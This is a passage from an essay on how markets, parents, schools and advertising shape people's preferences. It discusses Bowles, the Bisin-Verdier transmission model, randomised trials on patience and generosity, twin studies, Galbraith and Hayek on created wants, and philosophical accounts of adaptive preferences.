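Writers such as Joseph Schumpeter and Karl Polanyi had matched types of economy with types of values, but in his 1998 article on endogenous preferences, Bowles found their books "surprisingly bereft of causal arguments". He proposed five ways in which markets and other economic institutions might change what people want.

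The first is by *framing* a situation. Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues ran experiments in which one player proposed how to split money with another. Some proposers had won the role in a quiz and heard the task described as an exchange. Others got the role by chance and were told to divide $10. Proposers in the more market-like version offered significantly less, although the sums were the same. By Bowles's test this is not yet a change of preference, because the players might become generous again as soon as they left the market setting. He says he knows of no evidence that the effect lasts.

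Institutions can also affect motivation by attaching rewards to things people already do willingly. William Upton studied 1,261 potential blood donors in Kansas City and Denver and offered some of them money. Among those whose past donations showed strong commitment, the people offered money were substantially less likely to give blood. Psychologists explain such results by saying that people want to feel they are acting by choice, and that payment can undermine this feeling. The money did no clear harm among Upton's less committed donors, and MacIntyre's chess pupil, whose teacher offered him candy, likewise had no love of chess to lose.

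A third channel is the effect of trade on norms. According to a study by Ammar Siamwalla, wholesale rice buyers in Thailand could easily check the rice's quality, so they could buy from strangers. Buyers of raw rubber could not judge its quality at the point of sale, so they relied on sellers they trusted. A reputation for honesty is therefore worth more to a rubber seller than to a rice seller. If people tend to copy successful people, or raise their children to be like them, honesty should spread more readily among rubber traders.

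People also learn from the tasks they do all day. Melvin Kohn and his colleagues surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work valued self-direction more in other parts of life, including in their children. Because independent men may also look for independent jobs, Kohn's group used data on the same men over time to separate the two effects, and found that jobs did change personalities. Robert Karasek got a similar result in Sweden between 1968 and 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

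Finally, economic life changes how children are brought up. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and concluded that how a society got its food predicted whether its adults trained children mainly to comply or to assert themselves. Other studies found that hunter-gatherers encouraged independence while farming societies with marked differences of rank encouraged obedience, and that adults in each showed the trait encouraged in them as children.

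Bowles admitted that the evidence for most of these channels would not convince a determined sceptic. But the channels do make the older theories easier to test. Someone who thinks that school trains pupils for work can now look separately for evidence that it does so through rewards, daily tasks or the examples that teachers set.

### A model of parents and strangers

Even if parents and other people both shape a child's wants, it is hard to see what follows for a whole population over several generations. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a mathematical model to find out.

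In the model every adult has one of two traits, such as a love of music or a love of football, and every parent has one child. The child starts with neither trait. With probability d the parent succeeds in passing on her own. If she fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from the population. Let q be the share of adults who love music. A music lover's child then grows up to love music with probability

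d + (1 − d)q.

If d = 0.3 and q = 0.4, this comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Nearly half of these children (0.28 out of 0.58) got their love of music from someone other than their parents.

To see how the share of music lovers changes, we can count the children who switch. Write e for the success rate of football-loving parents. A child switches from music to football if her parents love music, their teaching fails, and the adult she copies loves football. Such children make up q(1 − d)(1 − q) of the population. By the same reasoning, the children who switch from football to music make up (1 − q)(1 − e)q. Subtracting the first from the second gives

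change in q = q(1 − q)(d − e).

With e = 0.1, music loses 16.8 per cent of all children and gains 21.6 per cent, so its share rises from 40 to 44.8 per cent in a generation. If d and e never change, the trait that parents pass on more successfully eventually spreads to everyone, however small its advantage.

But Bisin and Verdier assume that parents choose how hard to teach. They explain why parents make the effort by assuming *imperfect empathy*, meaning that parents care about their child's future but judge it by their own preferences. A parent who cared only about whether her child got what he wanted might not mind which sport or art he loved. A music-loving mother with imperfect empathy correctly foresees that if her son loves football he will spend his weekends on the pitch, but she sees those weekends as wasted. If she were the pianist's mother, she would use her own ranking rather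 than either of the rankings her daughter would have with or without lessons.

Let m be how much better a music-loving parent thinks it is to have a child who loves music, and f the corresponding figure for football-loving parents. If music is already common, a child will probably pick it up anyway, so a lesson at home makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − q of cases. When effort d costs the parent d²/2, her best choice works out as

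d = (1 − q)m, and likewise e = qf.

Parents in a minority therefore teach harder, because they cannot leave the job to strangers. With m = 0.5 and f = 0.25, we get the success rates used above, 0.3 and 0.1. As music spreads, its lovers relax and the football parents try harder, until both succeed equally often. That happens when

q = m/(m + f),

or two-thirds in this example. Neither trait dies out. The model thus offers an explanation of why religious and ethnic minorities can keep their ways for generations among a much larger population, without assuming that those ways bring any material advantage.

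Imperfect empathy matters for this result. In a shorter paper of the same year, Bisin and Verdier (2001) show that when parents in their model judge a child's life by the child's own preferences, the population's preferences become uniform. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, reach a similar conclusion and find that history and expectations together determine which trait prevails.

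When both groups teach, part of their effort cancels out. If the music parents cut their success rate from 0.3 to 0.2 and the football parents stopped teaching, the difference d − e would still be 0.2, so the population would change exactly as before with less effort from both groups. Bisin and Verdier therefore call the actual pattern inefficient. However, this argument assumes that teaching is only a burden, and a father who enjoys taking his daughter to football matches may not find it one.

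Whether a mixture of traits lasts also depends on how the influences of home and the outside world combine. Bisin and Verdier describe a variant in which a parent's teaching takes hold only if an outsider whom the child meets shares the parent's trait. Small minorities then mostly fail to pass on their trait, and they disappear. Their later survey, *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (2023), discusses models in which a child ends up with a blend of her parents' trait and the average in society. Those populations usually become more uniform as well. Which model is right is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one want to another. Bowles, for example, cites evidence that parents pass on very little of their particular tastes in food to their children, even though differences between ethnic groups persist. In the terms of the model, d is small, and the child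 takes after the people around her.

Imperfect empathy does not describe every parent either. A miner who hopes his son will never go down a pit may fit the model, because he is judging mining by his own dislike of it. It is harder to fit a father who loves football and has never understood music, but pays for his daughter's piano lessons because he wishes he had. He wants her to have a preference that he lacks, which is what Callard's aspirants want for themselves.

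### Wants built from what other people do

Bisin and Verdier treat a preference as a unit that a child adopts whole from one person. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give social influence a larger role. They model a person as if she had a language model in her brain, a program that continues a text by predicting what is likely to come next. In their account, people decide what to do in much the same way, by completing a pattern from their memories and present situation rather than by first looking up a ranking of options.

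Suppose the pianist is at a friend's party and someone lifts the lid of the piano. On this model, she sits down to play because that is what usually happens next, given what she has seen pianists do, heard people say about them and been praised for. Approval and disapproval, which Leibo and colleagues call *sanctions*, help set this pattern. If most of these influences came from other people, so did most of what we would call her preference, and it makes little sense to ask which one of them she got it from.

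Such a model handles variation between settings well. Leibo and colleagues point out that people act one way with friends, another with family and another at the office. But this makes it harder to say what a person's preferences are, since Bowles required a preference to persist from one situation to the next. Perhaps the person's tendency to respond to company in a certain way persists. The model also needs room for inborn likes and dislikes. Leibo and colleagues ask readers to judge the model by its usefulness and do not claim that it describes how people "really are". Its success in explaining social conventions would therefore not show where a particular woman's love of the piano came from.

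### Children who do not take after anyone

Theories of socialisation can predict the share of music lovers in a town without predicting what any one child will love, so the common complaint that they turn people into puppets is mistaken in its simplest form. If a child of music lovers has a 0.58 probability of loving music, 42 in every hundred such families have a child who prefers football. Still, Bowles himself considers the "oversocialized" human being of sociology as unrealistic as the undersocialised one of economics. In Bisin and Verdier's model, a child who departs from her parents' tastes does so only by copying somebody else, never by thinking about what she has been taught and deciding against it.

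Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby studied a Mexican village and concluded that every stable society contains misfits whose character does not suit its way of life. When the economy changes, some of these misfits are well suited to take advantage of it. They become rich or powerful, gain influence over schools and laws, and so shape the next generation. A theory that assumes upbringing always works would have trouble explaining where such people come from.

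The best-known evidence of resistance in schools comes from the British sociologist Paul Willis. For *Learning to Labour* (1977), he followed twelve working-class boys in an English industrial town who mocked their teachers, despised the pupils who obeyed, and saw manual work as proper work for men. School had not trained them to be punctual and respectful, yet they took the kind of factory jobs their fathers had. Bowles and Gintis would have predicted much the same outcome, but the boys reached it by defying the school routines that were supposed to produce it.

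Willis's boys seem to have learned what to want mainly from one another and from the men they knew. Similarly, the linguist William Labov found that people in Philadelphia pick up accents from friends and rivals, not from teachers or radio announcers. Bowles thinks that people acquire many preferences in the same way. If so, a school may influence its pupils' wants less by what it teaches than by which pupils it puts together. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar children who differed in either their lessons or their classmates, but not both.

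## What experiments show about schooling and preferences

To learn how a school affects what its pupils want, researchers need to compare groups of children who were alike to begin with. They can rarely find such groups in ordinary records, because parents choose schools and schools select pupils. Economists increasingly use a lottery to decide which children are offered a programme, and later have both groups make choices with real toys or money at stake. This comparison can show that the programme changed what children did, but showing that it changed what they want requires further evidence.

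### Changed behaviour and changed wants

Bowles tests the effect of payments by checking whether a person keeps up the behaviour without them, and the same test works for schools. A girl who waits her turn in class may only be following a classroom rule. If she still waits her turn three years later, in a playground where nobody enforces the rule, she may well have come to care about fairness.

A change in attitudes can spread to new situations without lasting. Bowles describes an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people work on different sets of tasks for less than four hours. Nobody mentioned family or way of life, yet people's attitudes to these subjects shifted depending on which tasks they had done. A shift that appears this quickly may also fade within a week.

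A change in behavior that carries over to other settings and lasts may still not be a change in wants, because people's beliefs and skills carry over too. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, shows how a researcher can mistake a change in beliefs for a change in wants. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish proposer may offer half because she expects the other player to refuse anything less. If presenting the game as a market leads her to expect that low offers will succeed, she will offer less without having become more selfish. This could explain the lower offers that Hoffman's group saw in their market-like game. Carpenter therefore measured generosity before and after people bargained, using *dictator games*, in which the other player has to accept whatever she is given. He still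 found that market competition made people less generous, though he measured this straight after the bargaining.

Skills cause a similar problem. A pupil who learns how compound interest works may start saving even though she cares no more about her future than before. Kaiser and Menkhoff, in *Financial education in schools*, combined 37 studies and found that lessons about money raised pupils' knowledge by 0.33 standard deviations but changed their financial behaviour by only 0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, the first gain moves an average child above about 63 per cent of untaught children, and the second moves her above about 53 per cent.

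Researchers can also mistake obedience for a change in preferences. After eight weeks of lessons on the benefits of saving, children can guess what their teacher hopes to see. A good study therefore tests the children without the teacher in the room, and a better one tests them again after they have moved to another school.

### A year with a mentor

*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with children aged about seven to nine in Bonn and Cologne. All 590 families had a low income, parents without university-entrance qualifications, or a single parent. The researchers randomly chose 212 of the families and offered the child a mentor, usually a student who volunteered to spend an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year. Mentor and child went to the zoo, cooked or just talked. Children with a mentor averaged about 23 meetings, or 92 hours.

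The researchers gave each child a score for *prosociality*, roughly concern for and trust in other people. In each of three dictator games, the child divided tokens between herself and a child she would never meet, knowing that both could exchange the tokens for toys. The child also said how much she trusted people, and her mother rated how considerate she was. After the programme, children whose families had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others. Two years later the difference was still 0.22. About a quarter of the selected children never got a mentor, and the estimated effect on those who did was larger, at 0.40 just after the programme.

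The mentors had been gone for two years by then, so the result does fairly well on Bowles's test. But trust is a belief, and a child might trust people more because she has met a reliable mentor. The mothers' ratings rose too little to rule out chance. The dictator games come closest to measuring what a child wants for other people, and taken alone, they showed a statistically significant effect just after the programme.

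The mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the mothers in the trial, but hardly differed from them in patience or willingness to take risks. The children's patience and risk-taking did not change. This fits Bisin and Verdier's model, in which children copy the adults they spend time with. Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the effect to the example of a more prosocial adult and another 20 per cent to more time spent on things like conversation and games. Those percentages assume that whatever else the mentors changed was unrelated to these two influences, which is hard to check.

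A mentor may also have lasting effects by changing which secondary school a child attends. ECONtribute's *Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children* describes later research by some of the same economists, who found that mentoring can narrow the gap between richer and poorer families in the choice of secondary school. Most German parents make that choice at the end of fourth grade, so by the two-year follow-up some mentored children may have been influenced by classmates they would not otherwise have had.

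### Lessons in waiting

The most detailed evidence on teaching a preference in class comes from an experiment in Istanbul. Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, randomly assigned 37 primary schools to have lessons about the future in one of two terms or not at all. Teachers in the first two groups spent at least two hours a week for eight weeks on the lessons' stories and games. In one story, a girl named Zeynep wants a bicycle but keeps seeing other things to buy, and a time machine shows her what happens if she saves and if she doesn't. The lessons included no instruction to be patient. Another story has twin sisters who feel differently about waiting, and in one possible ending a girl takes the smaller treat at once and never regrets it.

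The researchers then asked the children to choose between two gifts now and a larger number in a week. Children who had just had the lessons needed 0.82 fewer gifts, on average, to agree to wait, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In later tests, children divided five tokens between an earlier date and a later one, when each token would be worth more. Six months to a year after the lessons, untaught children put an average of 2.23 tokens on the earlier date, and taught children put about 0.7 fewer. The choices in these later tests were anonymous, so children could not please a teacher by waiting.

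Nearly three years after the first lessons, Alan and Ertac traced 63 per cent of the children to their middle schools. In choices that involved waiting two weeks, those who had taken the lessons were still more patient, by 0.16 standard deviations when the earlier gifts came that day and 0.23 when they came later. By then the children had new teachers and classmates and were at an age when pleasing adults matters less. However, the effect had lasted mainly among pupils who were doing well at school before the programme. Weaker students had also responded at first, but their gains had largely faded.

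The evidence from outside the experiments is mixed. About 23 per cent of pupils who did not have the lessons got a low grade for behaviour at the end of primary school, and the lessons reduced that share by about ten percentage points. But the same teachers taught the lessons and gave the grades. In middle school, the children's own reports of their behaviour and self-control showed no effect.

Alan and Ertac do not claim to have changed the children's underlying preferences. A child who has learned to picture next week's toys vividly may want them more because she has a better idea of how much she will enjoy them. In that case only her expectations have changed, which is closer to discovering a want than to acquiring one. Or she may have started to think of herself as a patient person and enjoy living up to that, which looks more like a new want. A finding in Alan, Ertac and Gumus (2020),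 *Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?*, hints at the second explanation. After lessons of this kind, children planned to eat less chocolate on the earlier date, and then ate even less than they had planned. A clearer picture of the future could explain the plan, but it less easily explains why they ate less than planned.

### Preschools, classmates and textbooks

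Cappelen, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, used a trial near Chicago that assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a programme for their parents, or neither. When the children were six to eight, the researchers asked them to choose how to divide rewards. Those who had gone to preschool were more inclined to divide them equally, while those whose parents had taken part cared more about making the total larger, even if the shares were unequal. Both programmes were meant to prepare children for school, yet they changed children's ideas of fairness in different ways. Educators may therefore affect these ideas even when they try not to.

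The Abecedarian Project, an American trial that gave some poor children intensive care and teaching from infancy, had a much longer follow-up. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* reports that participants who had received the programme were more likely to reject unequal splits in an ultimatum game, including splits in their own favour, even when rejection cost them a lot. School rules could not have sustained this behaviour for forty years. But the programme also improved some participants' education and health, and a person with a better job can more easily afford to turn down money on principle.

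In *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, Rao (2018) used a policy in Delhi to study the effect of classmates more or less separately from that of lessons, although the two usually come together. From 2007, many expensive private schools had to reserve places for poor children, so new year groups had poor pupils while older year groups in the same schools did not. Rao compared 2,364 pupils in 17 schools, including some schools that the policy did not affect. Rich pupils with poor classmates were more generous, preferred more equal divisions, and were less likely to discriminate against poor children. In one test, pupils picked teammates for a relay race and could lose a prize if they avoided a fast runner because he was poor.

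Personal contact seems to have caused these changes. Some teachers formed study groups by alphabetical order, so chance partly decided which rich children worked with poor ones. The fall in discrimination may reflect better-informed beliefs, since a boy who has worked with poor children may have learned that he likes them. A general taste for equal shares is harder to explain this way. Rao tested the pupils while they still had poor classmates, so his results do not show what happens once they no longer do.

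Textbooks can also change attitudes. China introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, starting in different years in different provinces. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those from the last classes to use the old books with those from the first classes to use the new ones. The new books made students think better of China's system of government and distrust free markets more, largely as officials had intended. The students had already left school when they were surveyed, but many of the questions concerned how well institutions work, so the survey measured beliefs at least as much as preferences. Evidence that the books changed students' behaviour was mixed.

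By contrast, economics courses seem to have little effect on how selfish students are. Economists have worried for decades that their courses make students more selfish, because economics students often give less and cooperate less than others. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier (2003) studied whether students in Zurich gave to two charitable funds each semester. Business students gave less often than others, but they already did so when they arrived. In *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?*, Girardi and colleagues (2024) followed students through four different microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on selfishness, whatever the course covered. Students of twenty may be harder to change than children of eight, or a semester of economics may be too little to change them.

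### Having a ranking at all

So far we have assumed that people have a definite ranking of their options, which education can change. But real choices can be as inconsistent as those of the stamp collector whose preferences ran in a circle. Suppose a woman has $10 to spend on fruit. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and she buys two apples and four pears. She could have bought four apples and two pears for $8, so she seems to prefer the first basket. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends her $10 on four apples and two pears, although the first basket would now cost only $8. If she would always rather have more than less, no fixed ranking fits both choices. Economists measure this inconsistency by how much they would have to shrink her budget to remove it. Here the answer is a fifth, so she scores 0.8 out of 1.

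Kim and colleagues (2018), in *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, used tests of this kind in Malawi, where a programme had given a randomly chosen group of girls financial support for a year of secondary school. When tested some years later, the girls who had received the support had progressed further in school and made more consistent choices than those who had not.

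This raises a different problem from a change in generosity or patience. If a girl's choices contradict one another, an adviser who wants to give her what she prefers has no definite goal. Schooling may then help create the ranking that welfare economists treat as given. But the Malawi results also fit another explanation, that the girl had a clear ranking all along and made mistakes in working out what she could afford. In that case, school improved her arithmetic and made her preferences easier to infer from her choices.

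In a German trial described in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2023), 4.5 hours of financial education made teenagers' choices more consistent over time but did not make them more patient. If someone whose choices are consistent over time would wait an extra week for a bigger reward next month, they would also wait a week for it starting today.

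Researchers often have to exclude inconsistent people when they measure preferences. In their trial in Uganda, Kaiser and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they had traced, because their choices were inconsistent or showed that they had not understood the task. This makes sense for estimating patience, but the estimates then describe only people who already had something like a ranking.

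### What twin studies add

Twin studies seem to conflict with these experiments. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, researchers put the difference down to genes. Write I for the correlation between identical twins and F for the correlation between fraternal twins. In the simplest model, the shares of the variation that come from genes and from a shared home are

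genes = 2(I − F), shared home = 2F − I.

If I = 0.30 and F = 0.16, genes account for 28 per cent of the variation and the shared home for 2 per cent. The other 70 per cent comes from measurement error and experiences the twins do not share, such as having different friends.

Cesarini and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, had Swedish twins make choices about money and estimated that genes explain about 20 per cent of the variation in generosity and in willingness to take risks. Polderman and colleagues (2015) reviewed fifty years of twin studies on thousands of traits and found that, for about two-thirds of the traits, the data fit a model in which a shared home has no effect.

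Political attitudes are a partial exception. Hatemi and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time*, found that the home children share considerably influences their political attitudes while they live there, but that much of this influence disappears at around twenty, when many of them leave. By Bowles's test, some of what parents seem to teach their children about politics is a response to living with those parents.

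A small effect of the shared home is still compatible with what the experiments found. Suppose half the children in a city get a mentor, and this raises their generosity by 0.27 standard deviations. The share of the variation in the whole city that comes from having a mentor is then roughly

½ × ½ × 0.27² ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2 per cent. A twin study might easily miss this, and it would count as an effect of the shared home only if twins always had mentors together. If every child got a mentor, all of them might become more generous and the twin study would find no effect at all, because it measures only differences between people. In Kosse's trial, average prosociality rose by 0.44 standard deviations in the two years after the programme, whether or not children had been offered a mentor. Growing up changed these children more than the mentors did, without explaining why one child was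 more generous than another.

The twin results are stronger evidence against a different claim, that differences in how parents raise their children explain most of the differences between adults. Parents who love music should not expect their two children to want the same things just because they raised them the same way.

### Which wants, and at what age

Patience is the only preference with enough trials to estimate an average effect with some confidence. Kaiser and colleagues combined eleven trials and estimated that educational programmes reduced impatience by about 0.05 standard deviations, but the margin of error includes zero. The estimated effect was about 0.18 in primary schools and indistinguishable from zero for people in their twenties. Effects seemed to fade after about 20 months, except among the Istanbul children.

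The pattern by age is less certain than these figures suggest, because children and adults mostly took part in different programmes. Results from primary schools also conflict. A trial in Bangladesh gave 14 hours of lessons to children in grades 2 to 5 and found effects only in grade 2, whereas Alan and Ertac had succeeded with children in grades 3 and 4.

Kaiser and colleagues' own trial avoids part of this problem by giving one course to people aged 16 to 82. They offered a day of financial education to shopkeepers in some Ugandan villages but not in others. Fifteen months later, the course had made no difference to patience overall. Among those aged 24 or under, shopkeepers in villages without the course allocated 77 per cent of their money to the earlier date, and the course reduced this share by nearly 15 percentage points. Young people offered the course also reported saving more. Their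 understanding of interest and inflation had not improved and they were not borrowing more, so the researchers think the course probably made them more patient.

However, the younger group had only 209 people, and the effect was about half a standard deviation, well above the effect of eight weeks of lessons in Istanbul. Another trial in Uganda gave 15 hours of financial education to youth club members, aged 24 on average, and found no effect on patience after one year or five. It would be unwise to rely on the larger result until someone replicates it.

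A good primary school programme can reasonably be expected to raise the average child's patience or generosity by a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, with some of the effect lasting two or three years. This is enough to make these preferences endogenous to a school board's decision about whether to run the programme, but far too little to suggest that a school can give pupils whatever preferences it chooses. Estimates for adults are close to zero, except in a few subgroups, and the Chinese study of political attitudes cannot cleanly separate preferences from beliefs.

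Most of these trials compare ordinary schooling with ordinary schooling plus something extra, such as 16 hours of lessons or 92 hours with a mentor. They do not measure the effect of the thousands of hours children spend at school, because both groups attended school. The trials also measure general tendencies like patience, which nearly everyone has to some degree, rather than love of a particular activity. None of them randomly assigned children to music or football and asked them as adults which they would rather give up, so they cannot show how much of the pianist's love of the piano came from her lessons.

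## When the origin of a preference counts against it

Randomised trials suggest that teaching can change what children want, though usually not by much. Discounting a preference because of the person's upbringing requires a further premise about what was wrong with that upbringing in particular. People often leave this premise out, as when they say that a woman wants to stay at home only because her family raised her to, and conclude that her wish matters less.

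Suppose Ruth grew up in a village where girls leave school at eleven to help at home. Her parents praised her cooking, and her aunts laughed at a cousin who hoped to repair tractors. At thirty, Ruth wants to look after her house and family and has no other ambitions. When her sister offers to pay for a bookkeeping course, she cheerfully says no. The pianist's parents also decided what their daughter would practise, but few people would feel uneasy about her love of the piano. A theory of which histories count against a preference should either identify a relevant difference between the two women or show that the unease about Ruth is only a low opinion of housework.

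### Wants that production creates

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that in rich countries production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. One family's new car makes the neighbours want one, and firms create wants on purpose through advertising, which cost about $110 billion in 1987, according to a later edition. Galbraith used this argument against the economists of his day, who held that even a rich country urgently needs to produce more because its people still want more.

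Galbraith imagined demons that fill a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. We would have every reason to help him find the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better to have fewer of them.

The economist Friedrich Hayek answered this argument in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that society creates most wants. He thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give pupils a taste for poetry, and he saw no reason to think less of that taste because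 a teacher had worked to produce it.

Hayek's reply refutes Galbraith's claim that wants must be "original with" a person to be urgent. Galbraith supported this claim by remarking that a hungry man does not need to be told he needs food. But a man with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well until a doctor tells him he needs treatment, and he may then want the tablets more than anything else he could buy.

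Galbraith has a better argument, which does not require wants to be original. He grants that a society may do well to satisfy wants with bizarre or immoral origins. He objects to crediting production for satisfying wants that it created. In his example, a man collects money for hospital beds while the town doctor knocks down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. An injured pedestrian needs a bed as urgently as any other patient, and the hospital should give him one, but his treatment doesn't count as a benefit of the doctor's driving.

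The same point holds for less sinister wants. Suppose a woman has ten wants and can satisfy eight of them. A firm gives her an eleventh and sells her the product that satisfies it. She now has nine satisfied wants, but still has two unsatisfied ones. Whether the firm has done her any good depends on whether gaining and satisfying a want is itself a benefit, or whether the only benefit is having fewer unsatisfied wants. Most people think the girl in Hayek's example benefits from learning to love Jane Austen, but largely because they consider the novels worth reading. Someone who defends the production of novels on that ground is no longer relying only on the fact that readers want them.

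Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could "deliberately determine" what consumers want. He thought they could not, because each firm competes with all the others and consumers learn more from one another than from any advertisement. Dold and Lewis (2022), in *F.A. Hayek on the political economy of endogenous preferences*, show that socially shaped preferences play a significant part in several areas of his work, although he told economists to take preferences as given.

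The concession is a bigger problem for schools than for soap manufacturers. A seven-year-old cannot compare several schools and choose the one she likes best, and in Ruth's village everyone recommends the same life. A state that runs every school would therefore have a harder time passing Hayek's test than a firm with forty competitors, even if the state teaches poetry.

If socialisation counted against every want it produced, it would count against nearly all wants, and so would not help someone choose between two learned ones. Critics of particular wants therefore need to identify which histories count against a want.

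### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences that people form because their options are limited. In the fable behind the title, a fox cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster saw this as a problem for anyone who judges arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm because he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. If people's wants always shrank to fit whatever they could get, every arrangement would satisfy them equally well.

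Elster calls wants of this kind *adaptive preferences*. Von Weizsäcker uses the term differently, for people's tendency to value more highly what they already have. Elster says the change happens "behind the back" of the person. He contrasts it with *character planning*, in which someone knows her options are limited and deliberately tries to change her wants. A runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and set out to enjoy it. Elster thinks she has done well, even though she, like the fox, has adjusted her wants to what is available.

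Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks none of Elster's several explanations of this contrast works as it stands. Elster describes the fox's change as purely causal, but the runner's decision presumably has causes too. He also suggests that adaptation is unconscious, but so are the processes that make people want food and sleep, and nobody considers those wants suspect. Finally, he says that the fox's wants are shaped by drives, while the runner's are shaped by what she wants to want. In a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife who wants to be perfectly obedient may suppress her dislike of washing the dishes without noticing. Her wants are also shaped by what she wants to want, yet she looks more like the fox than the runner.

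Colburn himself proposes that adaptive preferences come from *covert influence*, meaning an influence that could not explain the want if the person were aware of it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. A woman in the audience thinks she wants ice cream because it is delicious. If she finds out about the frames, she may decide she has good reasons to want ice cream anyway, or she may come to see the want as an alien craving. Either way, the hidden frames are no longer the whole explanation. Similarly, the fox could not go on sincerely calling the grapes sour if he knew he did so only because they were out of reach.

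The pianist can know everything about her lessons and still love the piano for the same reasons. Ruth's case depends on details of her past that nobody can see by the time she is thirty. Perhaps she loved school, cried when she had to leave, and within a year was telling everyone that books are dull. Or perhaps she never cared for lessons and learned to keep house from a grandmother she adored. Under Colburn's test, the first history counts against her preference and the second does not, although she turns down the same course in both.

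A change in her options might help to tell these histories apart. If a school for adults opened next door and Ruth signed up within a month, we would suspect that her contempt for books had depended on not being able to have them. If she didn't sign up, her contempt might still have started that way, because after twenty years she might be so used to calling books dull that the school would make no difference.

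Colburn's test has a bigger gap in that it misses open pressure. Ruth's father might have told her every day that he was raising her to be a housewife and would not tolerate anything else. None of this influence is hidden, and Ruth can explain exactly where her preference came from. Colburn claims only that deciding for oneself requires freedom from covert influence, so he can agree that something else has gone wrong here, but he does not say what.

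### Contentment in bad conditions

People who have been poor all their lives may never have formed the wants that others would expect them to have, whereas the fox in the fable had once wanted the grapes. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. A government that relied on these answers would have given widowers priority for medical care, even though widows were usually the more deprived group.

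The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who stay with husbands who beat them. One of them, Vasanti, thought of the abuse as something women have to put up with in marriage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Nussbaum counts such attitudes as adaptive preferences that come from lifelong habituation. This is broader than Elster's use of the term, since the person's preferences need not have changed.

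The origin of such contentment makes it poor evidence that a woman's conditions are good. Suppose that 90 per cent of women in good conditions say they are content, and so do 85 per cent of women in bad conditions. Hearing that a particular woman is content then multiplies the odds that her conditions are good by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. This does not show that her wants count for less, but it does mean that we have to find out about her conditions in some other way.

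Nussbaum holds that some things are good for people whatever they want, and that adaptive preferences are faulty because they don't match these goods. If so, Ruth's preference is faulty because of its content. A woman who cannot read lacks something valuable whether her parents taught her not to mind or she was born easygoing.

These examples also fail to distinguish between several things that Ruth, Vasanti or a widow in Calcutta might be doing. A widow may want to be healthy as much as any man does but have learned that complaining doesn't help. Vasanti called the beatings "painful and bad", so she still wanted them to end, but her expectations had adapted. And a woman may rank a bad option first because the others are worse. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in seclusion and wear the veil in public. They say openly that this limits their education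 and freedom of movement, but they also value the modesty and social standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". They have made a bargain, and an outsider who wants to help should improve its terms before trying to change their psychology.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tries to keep Nussbaum's concern without the condescension. On her account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and if she would probably give it up in better ones. A person can have such a preference without being irrational or incapable of running her life. Khader warns in particular against assuming that oppressed women think themselves worthless. According to a note in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*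 (2020), she points out that these women often compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

Khader's account is more precise about Ruth than "her upbringing made her want it". Cooking well and raising children are compatible with flourishing, so her love of them needs no correction. Her lack of interest in reading, or in having any money of her own, is a better candidate for correction, because it leaves her helpless if her husband dies or leaves. Her sister cannot work out just by thinking whether Ruth would lose this indifference in better conditions, because that is a factual question. Khader's account also relies on some agreed idea of basic flourishing, without which two of its three conditions would mean nothing.

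### Tests of whether a want is her own

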